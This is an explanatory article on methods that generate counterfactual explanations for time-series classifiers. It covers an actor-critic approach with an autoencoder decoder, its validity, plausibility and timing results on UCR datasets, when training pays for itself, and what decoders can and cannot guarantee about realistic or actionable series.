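The critic is necessary because a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't show how to improve a proposal. Its prediction varies smoothly between the two, so it can indicate when the actor's proposals are getting closer to earning the reward. The method needs only labels from the classifier, so in principle it suits pipelines like MultiRocket-Hydra that output no probabilities.

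The actor minimises this loss, averaged over a batch of examples:

−(predicted reward) + 0.5 · L1 + (L2)²

Taken literally, the formula would often discourage valid counterfactuals. Changing 140 voltages by 0.05 each gives an L1 distance of 7 and a squared L2 distance of 0.35, for a penalty of 3.85, while the reward for flipping the label is at most 1. The trained actor does flip most labels, though with large distances, so the program probably averages the distances over time points.

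The experiments used 13 two-class UCR datasets, with series of 24 to 2,709 points. On average, 95% of the actor's counterfactuals flipped the prediction, and the rate was mostly between 80% and 100%. Info-CELS and TimeX, which pulls each series towards an average of real ones, often came close to 100% but fell below 70% on some datasets. Glacier with an autoencoder fell to zero on some. The actor is thus more dependable across datasets than these methods, though not the best on every dataset.

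The plausibility scores come from three detectors that are not autoencoders, which avoids the circular comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the scores averaged about 0.15 for the isolation forest and close to zero for the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine. On GunPoint, the curves kept the overall rise and fall of the hand movement but had small irregular distortions, which the study attributes partly to the autoencoder.

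The study reports no sparsity score, but it notes that decoding spreads the changes over many time steps, which explains the method's large L1 and L2 distances. The largest change at any single point was comparable to that of TimeX and Info-CELS.

Reusing stored attempts during training mattered more for plausibility than for validity. Without reuse, the flip rate ranged from 50% to 99%, with a slightly higher median than with it, but the outlier scores of the valid counterfactuals were noticeably worse.

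### When training pays for itself

Training a network in advance costs time that a separate search doesn't. It pays for itself once the number of series to explain exceeds

training time / (search time per series − time per proposal)

If training took ten minutes, a search took two seconds and a proposal took almost no time, the break-even point would be 300 series.

The policy-learning study doesn't report a break-even point, but its timing comparison gives a rough range. The actor needed more total time than the searches on small test sets such as Coffee (28 series), ECG200 (100) and GunPoint (150). It was fastest on FordA (1,320), Wafer (2,000) and FreezerRegularTrain (2,850). The break-even point on these data therefore seems to lie between 150 and 1,320 series, depending on series length and the competing method. The totals include the time to train the actor but apparently not the autoencoder,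 for which the study tried four code sizes on each dataset. Including the autoencoder's training time would raise the break-even point.

The number of series needed before training saves time can vary widely, as Lang and colleagues' timings show. For the roughly 395 test series in Catching, SPARCE took 398 seconds including training, while an iterative search took 693. At that rate, SPARCE is faster overall for more than about 230 series. On Moving Box, SPARCE took 21,138 seconds and the search took 1,755, although the search almost never reached the target class.

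There is little reason to train an actor for a hospital that wants to understand one surprising diagnosis, but it might be worthwhile for a factory that explains thousands of alarms a week with the same classifier. Replacing the classifier would require new training, because the critic has learned the rewards of the old one. For the 5% of series on which the actor fails, an ordinary search could start from the code it proposed.

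### What a decoder can guarantee

A decoder always outputs a series, so the features computed from that output are consistent with one another. Its design can also enforce simple limits. For example, the LSTM autoencoder in LatentCF++ ends in a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so the decoded values stay within the chosen range after rescaling.

The decoder does not guarantee that a series will respect other physical limits. A decoder trained on recordings of an oven that heats by at most 5°C a minute may still turn an unfamiliar code into a faster rise. The policy-learning method keeps every entry of the code between −1 and 1, which rules out extreme codes but not those that fall in gaps between the training examples. If nobody has written a limit down, no program can check it, so whether the series respects it depends on how well the network has learned it.

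Small datasets make this harder. In the earlier LatentCF++ experiments, good networks were difficult to train on datasets with fewer than 500 series, and nine of the 13 datasets in the policy-learning study have 150 training series or fewer.

Schlegel and Seidl say latent-space methods preserve patterns that span the whole series, but warn that abstract codes can hide what a suggested change means. A doctor can't interpret "entry 7 of the code fell from 0.4 to 0.1" and has to compare the original and counterfactual curves instead.

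A decoder provides even less assurance that anyone could make the change happen. *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) gives the example of a counterfactual that would change a sleeper's predicted stage to deep sleep by making the person 50 instead of 60. The decoded recording might look real, because it could resemble one from an actual 50-year-old. The paper's model, CounTS, first infers the person's age from the data and then holds it fixed while it looks for another change. Its guarantees depend on causal assumptions, which a decoder trained only to reproduce recordings doesn't supply. CounTS also makes the predictions itself, so it would replace an existing classifier rather than explain it.
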